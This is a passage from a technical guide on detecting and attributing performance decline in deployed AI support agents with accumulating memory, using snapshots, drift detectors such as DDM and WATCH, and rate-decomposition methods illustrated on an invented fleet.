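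A frozen judge can still be wrong, and it may be wrong more often on new kinds of ticket. Having people grade a small random sample each month would reveal this. But Rao and colleagues found in their review of monitoring problems that correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or missing. They don't say how human grading should fit with model judges, and record only a workshop participant's question about it.

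### Saving the agent's state

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of an agent's full state at one moment, which the operator can use to restart the agent. With snapshots from months 1 and 6, the operator can later run the same tickets with the agent's memory from each month.

The snapshot should usually include the search index as well as the notes, because the index affects which notes reach the prompt, and rebuilding it with a newer search model may change their ranking. It should also include the agent's working files, unfinished conversations, and scheduled jobs, since a job such as nightly note condensing changes the memory. On a restarted copy, the operator must block any job that would email customers or issue refunds.

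The operator should copy all the parts at the same moment, ideally while the agent is paused between tickets. If the agent deletes a note after the operator copies the index but before they copy the notes, the restored index will point to a note that no longer exists.

Weekly snapshots would show that a memory had changed between two dates, but not which ticket changed it. This matters because memories can change abruptly. The AgingBench notebook, for example, lost 86 notes in one update. A log of every write, with the text before and after, would identify the ticket. To rebuild the memory as it stood before a given ticket, the operator can start from the previous snapshot and apply the logged changes in order.

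A workable schedule might be one snapshot at the start, one every week or every 500 writes, whichever comes first, and one before each reset or configuration change. The 500 figure is arbitrary, but a busy agent needs more frequent snapshots than a quiet one.

The operator can't copy some things. A live website will have changed by the time an old ticket runs again, and a courier's tracking service may have too. Saved responses from such services help only while the agent makes the same requests as before, and a fresh agent may look up a different page. Customers are even harder to reproduce, because an agent may ask a question that the original customer never had to answer. The snapshot also can't include a model on a provider's servers, or any fault in the way the provider runs it.

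### When storage or privacy rules out full records

The notes take up little space. A memory of 2,000 notes of 2,000 characters each is about 4 megabytes, so weekly copies over six months come to roughly 104 megabytes per agent, not counting the index and files.

Full prompts take up much more space. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents produce very large logs, often full of repetition. If an agent calls its model 20 times on one ticket with a 10,000-token prompt, a complete log contains 200,000 tokens, most of them repeated instructions and notes. The operator can save each piece of text once and refer to it by its *hash*, a short code computed from the text that is always the same for identical texts.

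Privacy can be a harder limit than cost. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls had slowed the 2025 investigation because engineers could not freely examine the conversations where the bugs appeared. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

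If the operator isn't allowed to keep customers' messages, they can record categories instead, such as "billing dispute, second contact, in German". With these, the operator can compare success rates within each kind of ticket and see whether the mix has changed. Categories won't show whether billing disputes have become harder. The program that assigns them also has to stay the same, because the operator can't reclassify deleted messages.

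Hashes preserve less about a task than categories do. They show exact repeats, but they can't show that two complaints are similar, because changing one word produces an unrelated hash. They are more useful for stored notes, where the operator wants to know whether the same note keeps appearing in failures. Short texts such as order numbers need a hash computed with a secret key, since otherwise anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

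The operator can't rerun a task from hashes or categories, so any comparison with a fresh agent has to happen before the deletion deadline. The operator could give a random sample of each week's tickets to a fresh agent on a test system, grade its answers and the deployed agent's, and then delete the text and keep the scores. The sample must include successes as well as failures, or the operator can't calculate a success rate from it.

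If a customer has their data deleted, the operator may have to remove it from old snapshots too. A restored agent will then lack some notes that the original had, so the operator should record how many notes they removed and from which snapshots.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance in 2026 covers part of this scheme. Rao and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discuss the difficulty of collecting logs from scattered systems, but they set no requirements and don't ask operators to record agent state.

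The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate go further and recommend monitoring how agents interact with memory, and logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The Australian Government's technical standard for its own agencies suggests checking memory for duplicate, stale, leaked or deliberately corrupted content. Neither recommends saving copies of an agent's memory at regular intervals.

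Both sets of guidance do call for *rollback*, a return to an earlier state known to be safe. But an operator can roll back with only one good copy, and restoring that copy may overwrite the bad state. The operator also needs the bad state to find out how the memory affected the agent's work.

Commercial guidance can also leave out memory. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises customers to trace changes in behaviour to configuration updates, model updates or shifts in inputs. An operator choosing among those three might attribute a memory effect to the inputs because neither the configuration nor the model had changed.

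AWS also recommends a rolling baseline for normal behaviour, so that legitimate changes don't set off alarms every day. This could hide slow ageing. If the invented fleet's 12.4-point fall were spread evenly over the five months after month 1, each month would be about 2.5 points below the one before, and an alarm set at 5 points would never go off. If the operator also kept the month-1 baseline, the same alarm would go off in month 4, when the fleet was about 7.4 points down.

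## What drift detectors can and cannot tell about the cause

An alarm set at 5 points below the month-1 baseline doesn't account for how many tickets each month's figure is based on. Drift detectors are statistical tests that account for this number. Researchers developed many of them for models that predict labels, such as spam filters, which stay the same until someone retrains them. An agent with memory changes from one task to the next, so the usual interpretation of an alarm can be wrong.

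### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

Let X be an input and Y its outcome, which here is whether the agent resolves the ticket. The probability of seeing a given input with a given outcome is

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) describes how often a given input leads to each outcome. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, customers might send more billing disputes while the agent resolves the same share of them as before. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), so the agent might now resolve a smaller share of the same kind of dispute. *Frouros* (Céspedes Sisniega and López García, 2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, defines concept drift this way whether or not P(X) also changes.

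Other authors use these terms differently. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) found that some kinds of drift have several names and that the same name is sometimes used for different kinds. An operator who buys a "concept drift" monitor should therefore check which quantity it tests.

In most of this literature, Y is the correct label and the model is a fixed rule. If a fixed spam filter makes more mistakes on emails that look the same as before, something outside the filter has changed. We can't infer the same about an agent that has been rewriting its own notes, because the agent isn't fixed.

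### The task and the whole prompt as inputs

Whether an accumulation effect counts as concept drift or covariate shift depends on what the input, X, includes. For an observer outside the agent, X is the task. If bad notes make the agent fail on tasks it used to complete, P(Y | X) has changed, which is concept drift.

The language model inside the agent receives the whole prompt, including the retrieved notes. Its weights are fixed, so an identical prompt produces each answer with the same probability in month 6 as in month 1. Only the mix of prompts has changed, so at the level of the model, the same decline is covariate shift.

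The connection between the two views is a short formula. If m stands for the notes in the prompt and t for the month, then

P_t(Y | X) = Σ_m P(Y | X, m) · P_t(m | X)

The first factor stays constant as long as the configuration, environment and scoring do, while the second changes with the memory. Suppose an agent at another company resolves 90% of refund tickets when its notes are right and 40% when they contain an old refund limit. If the old limit appears in 5% of refund prompts at first and 45% later, the success rate on refund tickets falls from 87.5% to 67.5%, even though the customers' requests and the model stay the same.

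A detector that receives full prompts will react to both new kinds of request and new notes retrieved from memory, while one that receives only the task text can't react to the notes. A separate detector for the retrieved notes won't isolate changes in memory, because a wave of billing disputes will make the agent retrieve more billing notes even if the store hasn't changed.

### A detector that counts errors

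The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, follows the error rate as results come in. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), calculate two numbers after each example i: the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation,

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

The detector stores p and s as p_min and s_min when p + s is at its lowest. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3·s_min.

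Suppose a support agent has failed on 160 of its first 1,000 tickets, and that p + s is at its lowest there. The warning level is then 18.32% and the drift level 19.48%. If the failure rate suddenly jumps to about 28.4%, the invented fleet's month-6 level, the calculation might go like this:

| Tickets so far | Failures so far | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | 16.00% | 1.16% | 17.16% | lowest so far |
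| 1,120 | 194 | 17.32% | 1.13% | 18.45% | warning |
| 1,250 | 231 | 18.48% | 1.10% | 19.58% | drift |

The operator learns within 250 tickets that the agent is failing more often. The calculation doesn't use the content of the tickets or the memory, so its result would be the same whichever had changed.

Gama and colleagues treated a significant rise in a learner's error rate as a sign that the distribution of examples had changed. They relied on a result from learning theory that the error rate should fall as the learner sees more examples from the same distribution. But this doesn't always hold for agents that write their own lessons. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got worse at the same puzzles after repeated updates from correct solutions.

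The method also assumes that the old data are the problem, since it responds to drift by training a new model on only the examples since the warning. On one artificial stream with abrupt changes, a neural network finished with an error rate of 0.2% using this method, compared with 35.1% without detection. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a reset that keeps only recent notes, which would be the wrong fix if harder tickets had caused the alarm.

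DDM averages over everything since the last declared drift, so a long good period can hide the start of a slow decline. ADWIN (Bifet and Gavaldà, *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*) instead keeps a variable-length window of results. It compares older and newer parts of the window and drops the older part when their averages differ by more than expected by chance. The dropped results may include the month-1 baseline, so the operator should save them elsewhere.

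Both methods assume that results are independent, but a single bad note can cause a run of failures. Suppose tickets come in groups of ten that share a note, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the error rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be if results were independent. In the example above, the true standard deviation at 1,000 tickets would be 1.94 percentage points instead of 1.16, so a drift level set three standard deviations above the minimum would really be only about 1.8 above it.

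### A detector that compares old and new tasks

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to guess which set each item came from. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance on items it hasn't seen.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. Suppose an operator takes the first messages of 1,000 tickets from each of two months, labels them by month, shuffles them, then trains the classifier on half of the 2,000 messages and tests it on the other half. If there is no real difference between the months, the classifier's accuracy on n test messages is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000 the standard deviation is 1.58 percentage points, so accuracy above 52.6% is significant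 at the 5% level. An accuracy of 56% would be 3.8 standard deviations above chance.

Small changes are easier to miss. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy were 53%, this test would detect the change only about 60% of the time. With 4,000 test messages, it would detect it 98% of the time. The method can work on text. In their experiments, a small neural network with 138 to 394 test items always distinguished between machine-learning papers from different subject categories.

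*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, needs no classifier. The operator chooses a measure of similarity between two messages and calculates

MMD² = (average similarity among old messages) + (average among new messages) − 2 × (average between old and new)

If these averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.10. To find out whether that is unusual, the operator shuffles the month labels many times and counts how often a shuffled split gives a value at least as large. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular measure of similarity.

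A significant result means that the messages differ, but not necessarily that they are harder. A classifier might distinguish December's messages from earlier ones because customers mention Christmas. A test can also miss a real change if the operator has reduced each message to a few features, because many different inputs can then look identical (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). This happens in a log that keeps only ticket categories.

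### What the four combinations of alarms support

An operator can run an input detector on the task text alongside an error detector. There are four possible combinations of alarms:

| Alarms | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | The tasks have changed, with no detected rise in errors | Worsening memory offset by easier tasks, or the reverse |
| Errors only | Quality has fallen, with no detected change in tasks | Memory, configuration, environment, scoring or unrecorded difficulty |
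| Both | The tasks have changed and quality has fallen | Whether the change in tasks caused any of the fall |
| Neither | No change large enough to detect | Small or slow changes, or effects that cancel out |

**Inputs only.** Many changes in inputs are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently did serious harm to the network's performance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a person. An operator who judges by eye which new tickets are harder for an agent could misjudge them in a similar way.

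When both alarms go off, the new tasks may not have caused the failures. Suppose a company adds a contact form that puts the customer's plan name at the top of every message. A classifier can now separate old messages from new ones almost perfectly, yet the tickets are no harder. If incorrect notes about refunds are spreading through the agent's memory in the same month, both alarms will go off even though the change in inputs caused none of the failures.

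The order of the alarms doesn't establish the cause. An input detector can run on the day a ticket arrives, but an error detector can't run until the ticket has been scored. If the company scores every ticket after 14 days, the input alarm may well come first even when the agent's memory degraded before the tickets changed.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new data. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a shift harms a fixed model. But if an aged agent does poorly on the newest kinds of ticket, the cause could still be bad notes about them. To find out, the operator would need a fresh agent's results on the same tickets.

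A change in errors without a change in inputs is the pattern an accumulation effect would produce by itself, but it doesn't prove there is one. The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 could also have produced it, since they affected the product and not what users asked for.

Unrecorded difficulty is harder to rule out because it enters the calculation the same way memory does. In the refund example, let m be whether the customer wants a refund on one order or on parts of several. Suppose the agent resolves 90% of the simple cases and 40% of the complicated ones, and the complicated share rises from 5% to 45%. The success rate on refund tickets again falls from 87.5% to 67.5%. If the log records only "refund", the operator can't use either detector to tell whether the drop comes from these customers or from the agent's bad notes, however many tickets they collect.

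Bayram and colleagues call such unmeasured circumstances *hidden context*. Their example is a system that predicts temperatures from place and date alone and gradually becomes less accurate because its inputs include no information about climate change.

When neither detector fires, that is only weak evidence that nothing has changed if the agent handles few tickets. The detectors can also miss a memory that helps on some tickets and hurts on others, leaving the total unchanged.

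### False alarms under continuous checking

Many standard tests assume the operator looks at the data once, after collecting an amount fixed in advance. An operator who tests each week's new tickets separately at the 5% level for 26 weeks has a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. Testing all the results so far each week gives a lower chance, because the tests share data, but it still rises well above 5%.

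Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a constant success rate of 60% and monitored it using a standard confidence bound with an intended error rate of 10%. The actual error rate was about 10% when they checked the bound at one fixed sample size, but quickly exceeded 10% when they kept checking as data arrived. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks restores the guarantee but delays the detection of real changes.

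Their own method uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often the operator looks and whenever they stop. It compares an upper bound on the original error rate with a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, and gives an alarm when

lower bound since deployment > upper bound at baseline + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest rise in error rate the operator is willing to ignore. If the true rise never exceeds it, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, for example 5%. In a simulation with 1,000 baseline examples, the margin on the baseline was about 2.5 points. With that margin, an agent with a baseline error rate of 16.0% and a tolerance of 5 points would set off the alarm once the lower bound passed 23.5% (16.0 + 2.5 + 5).

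When tasks may drift gradually, the quantity tested is the average error rate since monitoring began, which can delay the alarm. If the invented fleet's decline is again spread evenly, an alarm based on each month's own failure rate goes off in month 4. But the average failure rate over months 2 to 4 is just under 21.0%, less than 5 points above the baseline of 16.0%, so an alarm based on the average goes off only in month 5. (This assumes the same number of tickets each month, and enough of them that the margins are negligible.) *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average to date, so its alarm could be delayed in the same way.

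Podkopaev and Ramdas get around this by starting a new test at every time point and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee from a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm to an average wait of at least 1/δ observations before one. At δ = 5% that minimum is only 20 tickets, so a busy service would need a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a real change shrinks as the rise in errors grows.

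These guarantees limit how often chance alone produces an alarm, but they don't identify the cause of a real rise. They also require the true outcomes of at least some tasks. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that new cases are independent, so the promised false-alarm rate could fail to hold if an agent's memory causes runs of failures.

### Reweighting old cases to allow for new inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also tries to diagnose the kind of shift. Its method works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing unexpected has changed. For each new case, it calculates p, the share of earlier cases on which the model did worse. If the claim is true, p should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so many small values suggest that something unexpected has changed.

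The simplest bet on trouble multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − p, so a case with p = 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and a case with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. A bettor who starts with 1 unit would have about 110 after twelve cases in a row with p = 0.02. If nothing has changed, the probability that the bettor ever reaches c units is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

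WATCH adds weights to allow for a changed mix of inputs. If billing disputes double from 10% to 20% of tickets, each old dispute counts twice as much in the comparison, and every other old ticket counts 0.89 times as much. A second monitor looks only at the inputs. Prinster and colleagues interpret the two together:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
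| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept drift |

On medical spending data with a harmless shift in inputs, the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On small photographs, WATCH stayed quiet under moderate changes in brightness and gave an alarm under severe ones. The team also measured how many cases each method needed to detect harmful concept drift, averaged over 200 runs:

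| Data | WATCH, strict guarantee | Podkopaev and Ramdas, strict guarantee | WATCH, weaker guarantee | Podkopaev and Ramdas, weaker guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The strict guarantee limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, here to 1%, while the weaker one sets only the average time between false alarms, here 20,000 cases. WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee. Under the weaker one, it was only slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bike rental data.

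Slow declines may be harder for this family of methods to detect. In earlier tests, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the unweighted version reliably detected only sharp changes. It behaved similarly under slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift.

WATCH correctly distinguished the three situations in the table on the medical data, but each test contained only one kind of shift. A live agent can have new tickets and a worsening memory at the same time. Both monitors may then go off, and the rule would attribute the alarms to an extreme shift in inputs even if the new tickets were harmless. If only the weighted monitor goes off, the diagnosis is "concept drift", which could still mean anything listed in the errors-only row of the earlier table.

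A weighted monitor may raise no alarm even when the success rate has fallen. For example, if billing disputes were always harder and only become more common, the agent can fail more often, but the weights adjust for the change in frequency. An operator who wants to know about every harmful fall in the success rate also needs a plain error detector.

The choice of input matters even more for WATCH than for a simple two-sample test. Suppose the operator gives WATCH the full prompts, and a few of the early ones already contained the note with the old refund limit. As the note appears in more prompts, WATCH can treat the change as a shift in inputs and give more weight to the early prompts that contained it. Because the model's weights are fixed, prompts with the bad note fail as often as they always did. WATCH may therefore raise no alarm while the agent's memory steadily lowers its success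 rate.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables of data and small images, and they name AI agents as a direction for future work.

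## Adjusting for measured changes in the tasks

The reweighting that WATCH uses to decide whether to raise an alarm can also show how much of a fall comes from a change in the recorded mix of tasks. The operator needs the share of each kind of task in both periods and the agents' success rate on it. In the invented fleet, those figures are:

| Tickets | Share in month 1 | Share in month 6 | Success in month 1 | Success in month 6 |
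|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Disputes | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 71.6% |

Disputes, which were always harder, have doubled their share. The agents have also got worse at both kinds of ticket.

### Two ways to split the same fall

If the operator changes the mix first in the calculation, the month-6 shares and month-1 success rates give a resolution rate of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78.0%. The mix then accounts for the drop from 84.0% to 78.0%, and the remainder is the drop from 78.0% to 71.6%.

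The operator could just as well change the success rates first. With the month-1 shares and the month-6 rates, the fleet would resolve 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 50 = 78.8%.

| Order | Due to the mix | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | −6.0 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Success rates first | −7.2 | −5.2 | −12.4 |

The two orders give different results because the success rate on disputes was 30 points below the rate on routine tickets in month 1 and 36 points below it in month 6. Turning a fifth of all tickets from routine into disputes therefore lowers the overall success rate by 0.2 × 30 = 6.0 points at month 1 rates and by 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 points at month 6 rates.

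The difference of 1.2 points is the *interaction*, which arises only because both changes happened together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives a formula for it, which here becomes

71.6 − 78.0 − 78.8 + 84.0 = −1.2

If the interaction is zero, both orders give the same answer.

Demographers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations. Her method uses the average of the two periods' success rates to measure the effect of the mix, and the average of their shares to measure the remainder. For the fleet, this gives −6.6 for the mix and −5.8 for the remainder, halfway between the results from the two orders. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the interaction separately,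 which would give −6.0 for the mix, −5.2 for the remainder and −1.2 for the interaction. Both versions need only shares and rates, so an operator who has deleted the customers' messages can still use them.

With two factors, Kitagawa's average equals the *Shapley value* from game theory, which credits each factor with its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could change. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* treats the lack of a separate interaction term as an advantage because it makes the results easier to interpret.

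But averaging can hide a serious disagreement. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With simple linear models, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though only two of those reversals were significant at the 5% level. With a more complex pretrained model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

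The same could happen to an agent whose memory helps with one kind of ticket and hurts with another. Suppose that at another company disputes also rise from 20% to 40% of tickets, while success falls from 90% to 70% on routine tickets and rises from 60% to 80% on disputes. The change in the mix lowers overall success by 6 points at the old success rates and raises it by 2 at the new ones, so the average, −2 points, is not the effect at either set of rates.

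Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions and see no general reason to prefer one, but an operator deciding whether to reset an agent today does have a reason to prefer one.

Weighting the agents' losses by the month-6 tickets gives a remainder of −6.4, and weighting them by the month-1 tickets gives −5.2. The first figure is more useful for deciding on a reset, because today's tickets matter more to that decision. Reporting −5.2 beside it shows how much the result depends on the order of the adjustment.

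Sampling error may matter more than the order. Suppose the operator knows the shares from the full log but has graded only 500 outputs from each month, in those proportions. The standard error of the −6.4 is then about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −12.0 to −0.8. Nearly half of the variance comes from the 100 disputes graded in month 1, so grading more disputes from that month would reduce it most.

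### Comparing only the tasks that both periods share

Reweighting breaks down when a kind of task appears in only one period. If a company launches a product in month 4, its month-1 records contain no success rate for tickets about that product, and any figure the operator fills in is a guess. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the guess by comparing the periods on a *shared distribution*, which favours tasks that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of task x in the old and new periods, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

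p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A task that is missing from either period gets a weight of zero.

In practice, the weights come from a classifier like the one in the two-sample test, trained on equal numbers of old and new tasks. Each old task's weight is proportional to its estimated probability of being new, and each new task's weight is proportional to its estimated probability of being old. Tasks that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct period therefore get little weight.

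In the fleet, a routine ticket has a 43% probability of coming from month 6 (0.6 / 1.4), and a dispute has a 67% probability (0.4 / 0.6). The shared distribution works out at 72% routine tickets and 28% disputes, and the fall splits into three terms:

| Step | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From month-1 tickets to shared tickets, at month-1 rates | 84.0% to 81.6% | −2.4 |
| From month-1 to month-6 rates, on shared tickets | 81.6% to 75.9% | −5.7 |
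| From shared tickets to month-6 tickets, at month-6 rates | 75.9% to 71.6% | −4.3 |

The first term covers tasks that were already hard in the old period and have become more common. The second term is the remainder, measured on comparable tasks. The third term covers tasks that were rare or absent in the old period.

The method adds little here because both kinds of ticket are common in both months. It is more useful when the two periods have few kinds of task in common. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from US census records of people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. They attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to the third term and almost none to the second. This is correct because the training data included no one over 25.

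The third term needs more caution when the agent has memory. Suppose another company's agent handles only returns in month 1 and resolves 85% of them. In month 6 it still resolves 85% of returns, but a quarter of its tickets are now warranty claims, of which it resolves 45%. Its overall success rate has fallen from 85% to 75%, and the method assigns all 10 points to the third term. But if a fresh agent would resolve 65% of the warranty claims, bad notes account for 5 of the 10 points. You can't detect this from the month-1 records, because they contain no warranty claims.

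### Splitting the fall by mechanism or by subgroup

A single figure for the mix can combine several changes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a change in performance among *causal mechanisms*, the processes that produce each variable from its direct causes. Suppose a company starts selling to more small businesses, which raise more disputes than other customers. The log will show a change in both customers and tickets, but only the mechanism that produces the mix of customers has changed, since small businesses raise disputes at the same rate as before. The method therefore assigns the loss in performance to the change in customers instead of dividing it between customers and tickets.

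The method estimates performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms, then uses Shapley values to divide the change in performance among the mechanisms. In one test, the team trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the US Midwest, after deliberately removing older patients from the data. They then applied the model in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to the difference in age. When the team added older patients to the training data, the performance gap shrank by 36.6%.

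The operator must know which variables cause which and have recorded all of them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that the correct attribution for the same fall in performance can depend on the direction of causation, which the operator generally can't determine from the data alone.

The method cannot include memory by treating the retrieval of notes as one more mechanism. It reweights old cases, so anything in the new period must also have occurred in the old one. No month-1 ticket could have used a note that the agent wrote in month 4, so there are no old cases to reweight.

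An average can also hide where performance fell. The fleet's 4-point fall on routine tickets could mean a small loss everywhere, or a 20-point loss on a fifth of them and no change on the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for groups with large losses. The operator chooses the smallest group worth finding and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT then tests whether any group exceeds that loss because of a change in inputs, or because of a change in outcomes for the same inputs. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and another to test it, because a group picked for its poor results will have done badly partly by chance.

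In one of their studies, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1% accuracy on average when it moved to a second hospital, but 15.4% in a group containing 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Once they corrected it, the test no longer detected a significant loss from changed inputs.

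If an agent's performance loss is concentrated in one group of tickets, the operator can start by checking, for example, the notes that the agent retrieves for that group. The pattern doesn't prove that the notes are at fault, because a new refund rule for one product would produce the same pattern.

### Turning free-text tasks into categories

All these methods need features that describe each task, but customers write in free text. One approach is to take a random sample of first messages from both months, remove the dates and have people draw up categories from them. A language model can then sort the remaining messages into those categories. People should check some of its labels from each month, because the model may label new kinds of ticket less accurately.

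Adjusting for topic alone may miss differences in difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) sorts tasks by whether they require a single tool call, several steps, a direct answer or a clarifying question. A refund on one order and a refund on parts of several orders have the same topic, but the second probably takes more steps.

Predefined categories can also miss unexpected changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, therefore use measures based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They studied the first messages of real chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. On one measure, where values near 0 indicate very different prompts, comparisons between time periods averaged 0.54 and comparisons between places averaged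 0.05. A support operator could cluster the embeddings of both months' tickets and use the clusters as categories, or give the embeddings directly to the classifier in the shared-distribution method.

Very detailed features let the classifier identify the month of nearly every ticket, which leaves few comparable tickets. But if the features have too little detail, real changes in the tasks end up in the remainder. Cai and colleagues saw something like this with two models that classified satellite images. The middle term was close to zero for an ordinary model and 5.3 points for one trained to find features that looked alike in old and new images. The models themselves also differed, but the result is a reason not to choose features because they look stable over time.

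Every feature must come from the task input alone. Suppose an operator at another company treats long conversations as a separate category. In month 1, 20% of conversations are long, and the agent resolves 50% of those and 95% of the short ones. Bad notes in the agent's memory then cause it to ask needless questions, which raises the share of long conversations to 50%. Overall success falls from 86.0% to 72.5%. The success rate within each category hasn't changed, so the calculation attributes the entire 13.5-point drop to a change in the task mix. But customers are asking for the same things as before, and the bad notes caused the whole drop.

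Tool calls, retrieved notes, escalations and the agent's own labels create the same problem. Even "second contact" is a doubtful category, since a customer may have written again because the agent failed the first time.

The log must also record tasks the same way throughout. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) simulated a database fault that set the recorded activity of half a music service's users to zero. When they reweighted old data to match the faulty records, their estimate of a model's performance was off by 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 when they assumed nothing had changed. When users really had become less active, reweighting was off by 0.01. An operator should therefore rule out a broken form or a new labelling model as the cause of a change in categories before adjusting for it.

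### Whether the remainder is the accumulation effect

The fleet's remainder of −6.4 points measures the harm done by memory if a fresh agent could still resolve 90% of routine tickets and 60% of disputes in month 6. F, the fresh agent's success rate on the month-6 tickets, would then be 78.0%. But *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a term can also reflect measurement error, a different definition of the outcome, or a missing variable that helps predict the outcome.

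Tasks may have become harder within a category. Suppose agents resolve 70% of disputes about a single charge and 40% of disputes about several invoices, regardless of what is in their memory. If disputes about several invoices grow from a third of all disputes to two thirds, success on disputes falls from 60% to 50%, as it did in the fleet. That would explain 4.0 of the 6.4 points.

Cai and colleagues produced a remainder like this with a model that had no memory. They trained it to predict employment in West Virginia without information on education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method assigned 6.3 points to the middle term. A new model that included education, also trained only on West Virginia data, reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

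If the added difficulty is visible in the text, the remainder should shrink as the operator adds relevant categories. In the dispute example, it would go from −6.4 to −2.4. People can also rate the difficulty of old and new tickets without seeing the dates or the agents' answers. Neither check will help if the difficulty comes from something the customer never mentioned.

A configuration change usually appears as a sudden shift on one date in both new and old agents. If the log records each configuration version, the operator can limit comparisons to tickets that agents handled under the same version.

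However, a break on an upgrade date can come from what the previous model left behind as well as from the configuration. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history than when working from their own. AgingBench showed that further losses may appear weeks after an upgrade, as the new model rewrites the memory.

A scoring change also tends to produce a break on one date, but the agents' answers and tool calls stay the same. If the stricter judge had graded month 6 but not month 1, the remainder would have doubled to −12.8 points. Regrading old outputs would reveal this. Epidemiologists face a similar problem. *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023* does not treat changes in age-specific rates as causal effects, partly because they may reflect changes in detection or registration.

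In the invented fleet, the configuration is pinned and the judge is frozen. If the environment hasn't changed either, the −6.4 points combine the effect of accumulated state with any difficulty that the two categories miss. Better categories can reduce the missed difficulty, but the operator has to give the same tickets to a fresh agent to measure the effect of accumulated state.

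## Running the same tasks with old and fresh state

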